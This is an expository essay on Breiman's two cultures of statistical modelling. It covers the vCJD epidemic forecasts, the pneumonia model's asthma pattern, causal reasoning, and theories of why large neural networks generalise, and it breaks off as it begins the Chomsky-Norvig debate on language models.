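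Hoadley was describing distribution shift, which can take two forms. The mix of cases, p(x), may change, as when a lender starts to attract younger customers. The relation between inputs and outcome, p(y|x), may also change, as when a recession makes customers with the same records default more often.

Breiman's remedy works for a lender, who can wait six months, see who has paid, and refit the model. It does not help with Cox's two questions. Determining the size of the vCJD epidemic would have required data on future deaths, possibly decades away.

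### Forecasting an epidemic from its first deaths

British scientists identified mad cow disease, or BSE, in 1986, and in 1996 the government announced that BSE might be the source of vCJD. By then about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the human food supply, according to an estimate in Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD*. In Britain, vCJD killed 3 people in 1995, 10 in 1996, 10 in 1997, 18 in 1998, 15 in 1999 and 28 in 2000. Curves fitted to these six numbers alone could give very different forecasts of later deaths.

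Epidemiologists instead used *back-calculation*, a method developed for AIDS. It relies on the equation

c(u) = ∫₀ᵘ f(u − t) I(t) dt,

where c(u) is the number of new cases at time u, I(t) is the number of new infections at an earlier time t, and f is the probability distribution of the incubation period. The equation says that a person who falls ill today caught the infection at some earlier time t and then had an incubation period of exactly u − t. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third.

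For cattle, Ghani and colleagues knew the number of cases and roughly how long the incubation period was, with their best model giving an average of five years. From these they could work out the infections and forecast cases for the next few years. Their forecasts from data up to 1995 were close to the actual case numbers, although the government's later culls complicate the comparison.

For people, the modellers knew the number of deaths and could estimate from the cattle model when people had eaten infected beef. But they did not know how many people one infectious animal would infect, or how long the incubation period was. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the infections occurred ten years before the end of 2000, by which time 84 people had died. If half of infected people die within ten years, there were 168 infections and 84 deaths are still to come. If only one in a thousand does,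 there were 84,000 infections. The early deaths are consistent with both totals, much as the early cases in D'Amour's simulated epidemic were consistent with two very different diseases.

Ghani and colleagues therefore ran the model with many combinations of assumptions and kept the ones that fitted the deaths up to the end of 1999, which left about 15,000 scenarios. The forecast they published in 2000 ranged from "a few score" deaths to 136,000, as Ingham (2003) reported for Agence France-Presse.

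D'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith also used back-calculation in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic* (2001). They found that the number of infections could be anywhere from a few hundred to several million. But millions of infections would fit the small number of early cases only if the average incubation period was much longer than a human life. Most infected people would then die of other causes before developing vCJD, so the epidemic would reach several thousand cases at most. *New Study 'Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* (Infection Control Today, 2001) reported that rival epidemiologists thought this too optimistic. The article also presented 136,000 as the rivals' estimate of the death toll, when it was the top of their range.

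The epidemic turned out to be small. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2003), in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, counted 129 UK cases by April 2003. Deaths had fallen to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002, and the group's best estimate was 40 more deaths by 2080. The UK total has remained below 200. The table shows how the group's upper limit fell as it added more years of death data.

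| Deaths included up to the end of | Upper limit on the epidemic |
|---|---|
| 1997 | over 1,000,000 |
| 1999 | about 140,000 |
| 2000 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 540 |

### For and against modeling the process

The vCJD forecasts support Cox in that no country had been through such an epidemic, so an algorithmic model had no completed epidemic to train or test on. The process model could combine the death counts with cattle records, slaughter rules, the victims' ages and a genetic trait that all the tested patients shared. By 2000 this was enough to rule out a million deaths, because deaths were rising too slowly and the victims were still mostly young.

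Ghani and colleagues also used the model to estimate how much a new measurement would narrow the forecast. Pathologists had tested 3,170 tissue samples, mostly appendixes, without finding an infection. They calculated that this result would lower the upper limit from 140,000 to 80,000 if the test could detect vCJD during the last three quarters of the incubation period. If the test worked only during the last half, the result would add no information.

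However, the 2000 forecast was nearly useless for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare. Its upper end was more than a thousand times its lower end, and the true figure was near the lower end. Two groups using the same general method on much the same deaths also disagreed greatly about the worst case. Knowledge of the process was not enough to narrow the range. The 2003 study attributed the fall in the upper limit since 2000 entirely to the decline in deaths and the stable ages of the victims.

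Even then, Breiman's complaint that goodness-of-fit tests often fail to distinguish between data models applied. A survey had found one infected appendix among 8,318, and Ghani and colleagues fitted their model with and without this result. Their best estimate of future deaths was 100 with it (range 10 to 2,600) and 40 without it (range 9 to 540). Both versions passed the goodness-of-fit test comfortably.

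Still, the wide range correctly showed the government that nobody knew. A process model can do more harm when it hides this uncertainty. Qingyuan Zhao (2021), in *Returning to Its Roots*, a commentary on Breiman's article, describes how analysts of the early COVID-19 outbreak put rough guesses into models with too many unknowns, ignored the uncertainty in the guesses, and got deceptively narrow intervals. One study from Oxford assumed that only 0.1 percent of people were at risk of severe disease and concluded that half of the UK might already have been infected by March 19, 2020. The conclusion made newspaper headlines, but Zhao points out that data from China and Italy had already shown the assumption to be impossible.

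### The asthma rule

The vCJD forecasters at least knew that their data did not cover the future. This limitation is easier to miss when a model scores well on a large test set, as happened with pneumonia.

In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set the networks' AUC (the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived) was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second data set the networks led by only about 0.02.

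The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules assigned a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia to patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

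A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that produced the pattern. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

They could have fixed the networks by removing asthma from the inputs, for example, or by retraining without the asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

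Nobody inspected the networks to check whether they had learned the rule, but it is reasonable to infer that they had, since two other methods had found the pattern. No patient was harmed. Although the case is often told as a victory for interpretable models, it shows a danger that the researchers foresaw and does not measure how often opaque models cause such harm.

The pneumonia case also does little to support the data modelers, since logistic regression, one of their standard tools, made the same mistake. The researchers caught it because they could read the model and knew some medicine.

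### Why the test set could not reveal the fault

The second data set, which Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed in 2015, covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 percent died. The original project had put 9,847 patients in a training set and the other 4,352 in a test set. Doctors had treated asthmatic patients the same way in both sets.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of asthmatic patients die under the usual intensive treatment and that 25 percent would die if they were sent home. A model that predicts 5 percent will be right about the asthmatic patients in the test set, while one that predicts 25 percent will look badly wrong, even though a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the second number. Caruana (2022) said in a lecture that a model scores better on the test set if it learns that asthma lowers the risk.

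A larger test set would have increased confidence in the same wrong advice. A later test set would not have helped either, as long as doctors kept treating asthma the same way. Using the network would itself have changed the conditions, whereas Hoadley worried about the world changing while a model stays in use. The network would also have given the same answers in the hospital as in the test, unlike a system that behaves differently when tested.

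Caruana concludes that whether a model is correct depends on its use. He considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under existing care. The same model is dangerous for a doctor deciding what care to give.

### What the additive model showed

Caruana and colleagues fitted the pneumonia data with a *generalized additive model*, which has the form

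log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a colored map that shows the same for a pair of inputs. The model resembles a credit scorecard, but it uses computer-drawn curves instead of dividing each input into ranges. It used 46 inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 pictures.

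Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here. But the neural networks had only a small lead on this data set. The article reports no additive model for the other data set, where the networks had beaten logistic regression by 0.09, so it leaves open whether a readable model could have closed the larger gap.

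The asthma pattern was visible at once in the new model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, two similar patterns that the project had missed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got care earlier or more aggressively. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana gave heart disease as another example and said he believed the old neural network had learned these patterns too. If so, the researchers had been right to worry about faults that the rules had not exposed.

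The curves also revealed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the data contained no values in that range. Whoever recorded the data had entered zero whenever a heart rate was normal or unmeasured, which was the case for 91 percent of patients.

A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. This is an advantage, but it has limits. The doctor can't get the right height for the redrawn term from the data and has to find it elsewhere. The repaired model will probably score worse on the test set, which has the same pattern as the training data. Readers also notice only the patterns that surprise them. If good treatment had made a dangerous condition look slightly less dangerous than it is, the curve would still have pointed in the expected direction, and the doctor might have left it alone.

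A readable model also does not show what causes what. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days. One patient had a predicted risk of 93 percent, and the six terms that contributed most were all drugs, including several for chemotherapy. The drugs were a sign that her cancer was responding badly to treatment. Stopping them would have lowered her score without making her healthier. Caruana and colleagues write that "the model is not causal" and leave the causes to human experts.

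### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, has a notation for this distinction. The expression p(y|x) is the probability of outcome y among cases in which x happened to be true, while p(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if someone makes x true. To decide whether to send an asthmatic patient home, a doctor needs p(death | do(send home)) for such patients. The pneumonia models instead estimated the probability of death among asthmatic patients under whatever care they had received.

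Cox's X-ray question is also about the effect of an action. Cox wanted models that were "potentially causal", though he warned that one type of study can rarely establish a cause. Efron similarly wrote that the ultimate aim of most statistical surveys is to identify causal factors. His example of a task where prediction is enough was reading handwritten addresses at a post office. Pneumonia is different because a patient's chances depend on what the doctor does with the prediction, while an address stays the same whatever the machine predicts.

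Breiman answered Efron that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith one can put in the variables it identifies as important. The pneumonia case counts against this if "important" means useful for deciding what to do. Asthma helped predict who would live, and a more accurate model would have learned this more precisely, but the added accuracy would not have helped the doctor learn what happens to an asthmatic patient at home.

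In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Pearl wrote that he had first taken Breiman's two cultures to be descriptive and causal modeling. On rereading the article, he decided that both were descriptive and differed in whether anyone could interpret the result. He thought Cox and Efron had noticed what was missing. But he defended opaque algorithms, provided a causal model first determines what they should estimate.

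A standard formula shows how the work can be divided:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z).

Here z stands for everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's survival, such as age and severity of illness. Choosing z requires assumptions about causes that can't be checked with a test set. Once z is chosen, a random forest or a neural network can estimate p(y | x, z), even if no one can interpret the model. Zhao notes that the same formula appears in Jerome Friedman's partial dependence plot, a common tool for interpreting black boxes. The plot averages a model's predictions over the other inputs, and the result has a causal meaning only if those inputs are the right z.

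In an exchange that Pearl published with his comment, the statistician Ying Nian Wu preferred to say that all models are for prediction. In his view, a causal model predicts cases from a different distribution than the training data, which would make causation one kind of distribution shift. Pearl objected that this hides where the information must come from, because questions about actions need experiments or assumptions about what experiments would show. He called research on transferring models between conditions futile when it uses only non-experimental data.

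Pearl's claim seems too strong if it covers every shift. A lender whose customers are getting younger can reweight the old data or refit on new borrowers, as Fair, Isaac did, without a theory of why people default. But Pearl is right about the pneumonia patients. If doctors sent almost no one with asthma home, there is almost no data for estimating p(death | home, asthma), and the formula cannot make up for that, whatever algorithm estimates its parts. A trial could provide the data, but sending asthmatic patients home at random would be unethical, so the doctors had to rely on existing medical knowledge about asthma.

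## Neural networks that should have overfitted

The asthma pattern was dangerous because doctors would have used the model under new conditions. A more basic puzzle in the 1990s was why large neural networks predicted new cases well when those cases came from the same source as the old ones. Standard theory gave little reason to expect this.

Breiman (1995) raised the question in *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*. He was struck by the growing emphasis on mathematical theory in submissions to NIPS, the main yearly conference on neural networks, and he did not think theory was critical to progress in machine learning. He listed the statistical theory that had proved useful in practice and said that even a fuller list would be very short. He also thought the field was treating one kind of network as a cure-all. The Mayo Clinic's neural networks had classified images of healthy and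 diseased bones with 95 percent accuracy on a test set, and Breiman got 96 percent with crude decision trees.

Breiman asked for "far fewer theorems" and "much more scientific inquiry and engineering". By inquiry he meant sensible efforts to understand what is going on, such as simulations, comparisons of methods, rough mathematical arguments, and simplified models like those physicists use for magnets. He then listed some open questions about neural networks: why networks with a great many parameters don't overfit, what their effective number of parameters is, why training doesn't end at a poor minimum, and when to stop training.

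All four questions are about the training method, and none is about improving predictions. Breiman already believed in the predictions but still wanted an explanation for them. In his 2001 rejoinder, he recalled going to his first NIPS conference in 1992 with "grim skepticism" and coming away a believer, because speaker after speaker reported test-set accuracies better than any he had seen.

### Bias, variance and counting parameters

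The reason to expect overfitting comes from a formula for a model's average squared error on a new case:

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var[f̂(x)].

Here f is the true relation, f̂ is the fitted model, and σ² is the noise in the outcome, which no model can remove. The second term is the squared *bias*, the error that would remain after averaging the models from many training sets. The third is the *variance*, how much the model changes from one training set to another. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has high bias. A wiggly curve through every training point has low bias and high variance, because other data would have produced a very different curve. The *bias-variance trade-off* is the rule that making a model more flexible lowers its bias and raises its variance.

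In linear regression with p parameters and n cases, the variance averages σ²p/n over the training cases. Going from 5 parameters to 50 makes it ten times larger, and when p reaches n, the equation passes through every point and reproduces all the noise. Many people therefore thought a network should never have more weights than data points.

An analyst can accept some bias to reduce variance. Suppose an unbiased estimate of some quantity has a variance of 4, so its average squared error is also 4. Halving every estimate reduces the variance to 1. If the true value is 1, the squared bias is only 0.25 and the average squared error falls to 1.25. But if the true value is 10, the squared bias is 25 and the error rises to 26. Halving the estimates therefore helps only when the true value is small.

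The rule about weights and data points did not hold for neural networks. By 2000 experimenters had fitted a simple curve with networks of different sizes. One hidden unit (4 weights) was too few, and two (7 weights) fitted well. A network with 50 hidden units (151 weights) also gave a good model, even though it had seven times as many weights as data points. Caruana, who worked on the pneumonia data, had suggested that the training procedure leaves excess parameters unused.

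Part of the answer is that the number of weights can be a poor measure of flexibility. Baldi, in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, traces the rule to centuries of experience with shallow models, mainly linear and logistic regression, and argues with mathematical examples that it fails for deep ones. A simple case is y = w₁w₂w₃x, which has three weights but can only produce a straight line through the origin. The same would be true if it had three hundred weights multiplied together.

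There was even a partial answer to Breiman's second question before he asked it. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, derived a measure of the effective number of parameters that the data determine. For a network trained with a penalty on large weights it is

γ = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α),

where α is the strength of the penalty and λᵢ is how strongly the data constrain the i-th independent combination of weights. A combination with λ = 99α counts as 0.99 of a parameter, and one with λ = α/99 counts as 0.01. A network with a thousand weights might have only thirty effective parameters. However, this explains the lack of overfitting by the penalty, and many networks predicted well with little or no penalty.

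### Vapnik's bound

Breiman praised some theory. He called one theorem of Vapnik's "elegant" and credited Vapnik's theory with a major advance, the support vector machine. This method separates two groups of cases with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Those nearest cases, called *support vectors*, alone determine where the boundary goes. To make the boundary more flexible, the analyst adds products of the inputs as further inputs. Adding every product of up to four inputs turns 30 inputs into about 40,000 features.

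By the older reasoning, 40,000 features should be disastrous with 10,000 cases. Vapnik proved that if a separating boundary exists, then

E[generalization error] ≤ E[number of support vectors] / (N − 1),

where N is the number of training cases and both averages are over training sets of that size. With 10,001 cases and an average of 300 support vectors, the expected error is at most 300/10,000, or 3 percent. With 6,000 support vectors the limit would be 60 percent, which is useless. The number of features does not enter the formula, though adding features tends to increase the number of support vectors.

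The proof uses a form of cross-validation, in which each training case is left out in turn and the boundary is refitted to the rest. If the left-out case was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and still classifies the case correctly. Only support vectors can therefore be misclassified when left out, so the share of left-out cases that are misclassified is at most the share of training cases that are support vectors. On average, this share of errors equals the error rate on new cases for a boundary fitted to a training set one case smaller.

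Breiman's example was the handwritten digit set on which his random forest had a 6.2 percent error rate. Each image has 256 pixels, so products of up to four pixels give about 186 million features, far more than the 7,291 training images. The support vector machine used these features to separate the training digits and misclassified 4.1 percent of the test digits. A neural network designed by hand for the same data misclassified 5.1 percent.

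Cox was less impressed by the separation. He wrote that Vapnik's theorem fitted the folklore about logistic regression, that complete separation is quite likely with many explanatory variables. Mainstream statisticians distrusted such boundaries because they thought them unstable, and Cox suspected that cross-validation might give a "misleading illusion of stability". He left it as an empirical question for each application. For the digits, the error was measured on a separate test set, so the boundary did work on new cases from the same source.

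For models in general, Vapnik's theory used a measure of *capacity*, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension h. This is the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so h = 3. With high probability, the error on new cases exceeds the training error by no more than about

√[ h (ln(2N/h) + 1) / N ].

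For 50,000 cases and h = 500, this is 0.25. For h = 50,000 it is 1.3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The formula has to cover the worst case, including the least favorable source of data, so typical cases can be much better. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* reports experiments with networks trained on simple functions. In some experiments, the error shrank exponentially as the number of examples grew, while the bound shrinks only in proportion to one over that number. In others, the error shrank at the same rate as the bound. The bound was therefore often too pessimistic for networks, but it could not be used to tell in which cases.

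### Efron's hidden bias

In his 2001 comment, Efron noted that classical statistics relied on nearly unbiased estimates, which need many more cases than parameters, while the new algorithms sometimes had more adjustable parameters than data points. If the bias-variance trade-off still held, he argued, these algorithms must succeed through some form of biased estimation. The bias had to be "lurking somewhere inside the theory", whether it was introduced openly, as in a penalty on large coefficients, less obviously, as in the pruning of a decision tree, or covertly, as in support vector machines.

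He worried that statisticians had so little theory for heavily biased methods. Without theory, he thought, numerical experiments tend to follow fashion. New methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them, and complicated methods are harder to criticize.

Efron had complained about "knobs to twiddle", and Breiman replied that a random forest has only one adjustable parameter and a support vector machine one or two. But an analyst chooses those settings before fitting, whereas the trade-off concerns everything the algorithm then fits to the data. Breiman mostly agreed with Efron on the substance. He wrote that methods handling thousands of variables with little loss of accuracy are surprising to someone with classical training, and he agreed that more theory was needed. But he said this was "not voodoo statistics", since some simple theory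 already helped explain forests. That theory puts an upper bound on a forest's error, based on the accuracy of its trees and the correlation between their mistakes, and growing more trees does not raise the bound.

Efron's guess has held up for the methods Breiman favored. A support vector machine is biased toward boundaries far from the data, and a random forest smooths its predictions by averaging its trees. Gelman's *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* describes Breiman's own research as work on "large regularized models". Neither Efron nor Breiman said where the bias might be in a neural network.

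In 2001 neural networks seemed to be in decline. Breiman reported that support vector machines were "beginning to supplant the use of neural nets". Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues write in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* that by the late 1990s most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each weight in a multilayer network. It was still used in psychological models and in practical applications such as detecting credit card fraud.

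In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, the lecture that goes with those slides, Geoffrey Hinton argues that the usual explanation for the decline was largely wrong, and that the real reasons were slow computers and small data sets. He also shows a 1995 bet between Vapnik and his Bell Labs colleague Larry Jackel. Jackel bet a dinner that by 2000 people would understand quantitatively why big networks trained on large data sets worked as well as they did. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would use networks like those of 1995. Both were wrong. In 2012 a deep network from Hinton's group won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

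### Networks trained on random labels

By 2015 many theorists hoped to repair the capacity bounds. A network's full capacity was clearly too large, but the networks that training could reach might form a smaller, simpler family. Some researchers measured simplicity by the size of the weights. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer instead proved that a short enough training run is stable, meaning that leaving out one training example hardly changes the result.

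Hardt and Recht were also among those who then cast doubt on this approach. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Hardt, Recht and two colleagues trained standard image classifiers on data from which they had removed any pattern to learn. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. They trained small versions of two well-known image classifiers, Inception and AlexNet, and some plainer networks. Even one with a single layer of 512 hidden units had more than 20 weights for every training picture.

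They replaced each training picture's label with one chosen at random from the ten, so that a picture of a dog might be called an airplane. They kept these labels fixed throughout training and used the same training settings as for the true labels. Because the new labels had no connection with the pictures, a network could get them right only by memorizing them.

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, with only moderately more training than the true labels required. They classified about 10 percent of the test pictures correctly, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training pictures almost perfectly but did far better than chance on the test pictures. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. When they replaced the pictures with random noise,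 the networks memorized those too. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.2 percent of the random training labels.

Any explanation of why a network predicts well must depend on something that differs between the run with true labels and the run with random ones. The architecture, the number of weights, the training procedure and the pictures can all be identical in the two runs. A capacity measure that depends only on these has the same value in both, even though only the network trained on true labels predicts well. The VC bound is also useless here, because a family of networks that can fit arbitrary labels on all 50,000 pictures has a VC dimension of at least about 50,000, which puts the bound on the error rate above 100 percent.

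This leaves room for explanations that take the labels into account. Vapnik's bound for support vector machines does so because it depends on the number of support vectors, which is not known until the machine has seen the labels. With random labels, almost every case tends to become a support vector, and the bound correctly ceases to guarantee anything. Researchers looked for a similar quantity for neural networks. But in 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed examples in which a trained model predicts new cases almost perfectly, yet even the best error bound that holds at once for every model training is likely to return is close to 100 percent.

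The experiment supports Breiman's practical criterion over the theory he had praised. Accuracy on an ordinary test set immediately distinguishes the two networks, while training accuracy and the capacity bounds do not. The result was also less novel than its reception suggested. Cox's folklore about separation in logistic regression describes the same phenomenon in a simpler model, and AdaBoost had already puzzled Breiman in much the same way.

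Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a hidden bias came from explicit regularization, which engineers usually add, for example by penalizing large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures. Turning it off lowered accuracy on new pictures, but accuracy stayed far above chance, and leaving it on did little to prevent memorization. These results count against explicit regularization as the main cause, but the training procedure could still have a bias that nobody put there on purpose. In *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* (2023), a post on Gelman's blog, a reader named Allister Bernard wrote that he had assumed regularization, "implicit and/or explicit", was what made such large networks work, and he overstated the results when he took them to have made that highly unlikely.

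### How training can favor some solutions

Such a bias is easy to find in linear regression. Suppose there is one training case, with inputs 1 and 2 and outcome 5. The model is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. The weights (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−95, 50) all do, so the data give no basis for choosing between them.

*Gradient descent*, the basic method for training networks, takes each step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this case that direction is always a multiple of the inputs, (1, 2). Weights that start at zero can therefore only move through points such as (0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 1) until they stop at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the perfect solutions. Training reaches it because of the starting point and the direction of the steps, without an added penalty for large weights, so researchers call the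 effect *implicit regularization*.

The explanation from implicit regularization has the form Efron predicted. If the true weights are (−95, 50), gradient descent will be badly wrong on a new case, just as halving an estimate is a mistake when the true value is 10. Implicit regularization therefore explains good predictions only if the real relation in the data resembles the solutions that training tends to find. Random labels have no such resemblance, and the same training procedure then memorizes them without predicting anything.

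Small weights are probably not all that training favors, even in linear models. When Zhang and colleagues transformed a set of handwritten digits before fitting a linear classifier, they got larger weights but fewer test errors. In deep networks it is harder to identify what training favors, because each training step depends on all the layers. One proposal is that training finds simple functions because more settings of the weights produce them. Memorizing takes up nearly every weight, while a network that has found a general pattern can leave many of them free. The mathematics behind this proposal mostly covers an idealized form of learning that averages over all possible weights, and researchers disagree about how closely gradient descent resembles it.

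### Double descent

In the usual picture of the bias-variance trade-off, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling as a model becomes more flexible and then rising as it overfits. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to models that fit the training data exactly. Test error peaked at about the size where an exact fit first became possible, then fell again in larger models, often to below the minimum of the U. They called the full curve *double descent* and found it in a wide range of data sets and models, including random forests and boosted trees as well as neural networks.

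Linear regression shows why error peaks when the number of inputs is close to the number of cases. Suppose there are 100 cases, p independent, normally distributed inputs that all affect the outcome, and noise with variance 1. When p is below 99, the noise adds an average of p/(99 − p) to the squared error of ordinary least squares on a new case. When p is above 101, many equations fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero picks the one with the smallest weights. The noise then adds an average of 100/(p − 101).

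| Inputs | Error added by noise | Share of the real effect missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 98 | 98 | 0% |
| 102 | 100 | 2% |
| 110 | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

With exactly 100 inputs, only one equation fits every case, and it usually has very large weights because it must match the noise. With 1,000 inputs, infinitely many equations fit exactly, and some of them spread the noise over so many small weights that it hardly affects the next prediction. Belkin and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for other models, in which a larger family of functions includes smoother ones that still pass through all the data.

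The last column shows the drawback. One hundred cases can reveal only 100 of 1,000 independent directions, so if the real effect is spread evenly over them, the equation misses 90 percent of it (measured by the squared weights). Variance has fallen, but bias has risen, as Efron said it must. This trade-off is worthwhile when most of the effect lies in the few directions in which the inputs vary most, which seems to be common in real data. The trade-off still holds in double descent, but the number of parameters is the wrong quantity for the horizontal axis, because a model with more parameters can have less variance.

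Parts of this were in print before Breiman's article, though few statisticians seem to have noticed. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work by physicists and pattern-recognition researchers going back to 1989. One of the papers, from 1998, is titled "Regularization by adding redundant features", which is a fair description of the bottom rows of the table.

### Explanation and description in 2026

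In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the future but blunt about the present. They write that no unified framework explains why or how networks learn to do so much, that people found the training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. Because every weight and every step of training can be measured, they see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information.

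They want a "mechanics" of learning modeled on physics. It would predict averages over a training run, such as test error, but would not offer worst-case guarantees. Their evidence that one is emerging includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve completely, simple laws found by experiment, and regularities that recur across very different networks. This approach is close to what Breiman meant by inquiry in 1995, and his examples and theirs both include the physicists' model of magnets.

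Some of the results do explain a network's behavior, by deriving it from the training rule. The best known concern networks whose layers are infinitely wide. With one way of scaling the weights, each weight barely moves during training, so the network behaves like a linear regression on a fixed set of features. Theorists can then prove that training reaches a perfect fit and calculate how well the network will predict. But real networks change their features as they learn, and they often predict better than the idealized ones. With a different scaling the features do change, but the mathematics is harder, and for several years it covered only networks with one hidden layer.

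Greg Yang later extended the second approach to deep networks and derived a rule for adjusting the starting weights and step sizes as a network gets wider. An engineer who follows the rule can find good settings on a small network and use them on a large one, which saves a lot of computing. This is probably the clearest practical success of recent theory. Yang's work explains how to keep training stable at any width, but it does not explain why the trained network predicts new cases well.

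Other results are descriptions, and the *scaling laws* are the most useful. Test error tends to fall as a power of the amount of data or the size of the network. For example, each tenfold increase might cut it by a fifth. Engineers measure the exponent on small networks and use it to plan large ones. Simon and colleagues list predicting these laws from first principles as an open problem. Double descent follows from a proof for linear regression, as in the table above, but for deep networks it is mostly an observation with a plausible mechanism.

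Skeptics think learning mechanics succeeds partly because its practitioners try to explain less. One comparison is with solar physics before the Second World War, when physicists knew what the sun was made of, how it produced energy, and how a star's mass is related to its brightness. Scaling laws resemble the relation between mass and brightness, but deep learning theory has little that corresponds to the other two, which would be an account of what a trained network contains and how gradient descent put it there. Defenders reply that physics also looked fragmentary until enough of it had been worked out. After reading the work behind Yang's rule, one critic conceded within days that he had been too harsh, but he still thought nobody had established why large networks predict well.

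Breiman's four questions are a reasonable test of this progress. Theorists can now explain why training doesn't end at a poor minimum, at least for very wide networks, where the solutions that fit the training data perfectly form connected surfaces that training easily reaches. They have mostly stopped looking for one effective number of parameters, because that number depends on the data and the training method as well as the network. Engineers still decide when to stop training largely by watching the error on withheld data. Theorists have proofs that explain why heavy parameterization doesn't cause overfitting in linear regression and some idealized networks. For the networks people use, no one can confidently give a much more specific answer than Efron's, that a helpful bias must be hidden somewhere.

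## Chomsky and Norvig on statistical models of language

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting each word from the ones before it. In 2011, ten years after Breiman's article, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Peter Norvig disagreed about whether such a model can explain anything about language, however well it predicts.

### Bees and falling leaves

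The disagreement began at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, where the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky what he thought of the trend toward learning from massive amounts of statistical information. Chomsky answered that there had been "some successes, but a lot of failures", according to Language Log's transcript, *Keynote Panel*. He said the successes he knew of combined statistics with some basic property of language.

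Chomsky's example was how children find words in continuous speech. In 1955 he had assumed that a learner could do this by looking for places where the next sound is hard to predict. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better if the learner also assumes that each word has a single main stress.

Chomsky objected to statistical work that ignores the structure of language. He said it relied on a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". He argued that someone who filmed many swarms of bees could predict the next swarm better than a bee scientist, but bee scientists aren't trying to do that. They do experiments, such as taking bees to an island to see whether they leave an odor trail. He also said that someone with enough videotape of the leaves outside his office window could predict their movements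 better than the physics department. Physicists instead study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist in nature.

An experiment can separate causes that always occur together in the films. The films might be very good for predicting ordinary swarms but useless for predicting what the bees would do on the island, just as the pneumonia data could not show what would happen to asthmatic patients at home.

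### Norvig's reply

MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) briefly summarized these remarks. Norvig, who worked at Google, first responded to that summary in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* and later revised the essay to quote the transcript. He thought Chomsky was really objecting to Breiman's algorithmic modeling culture, because its models are hard to interpret and are not meant to work as nature does.

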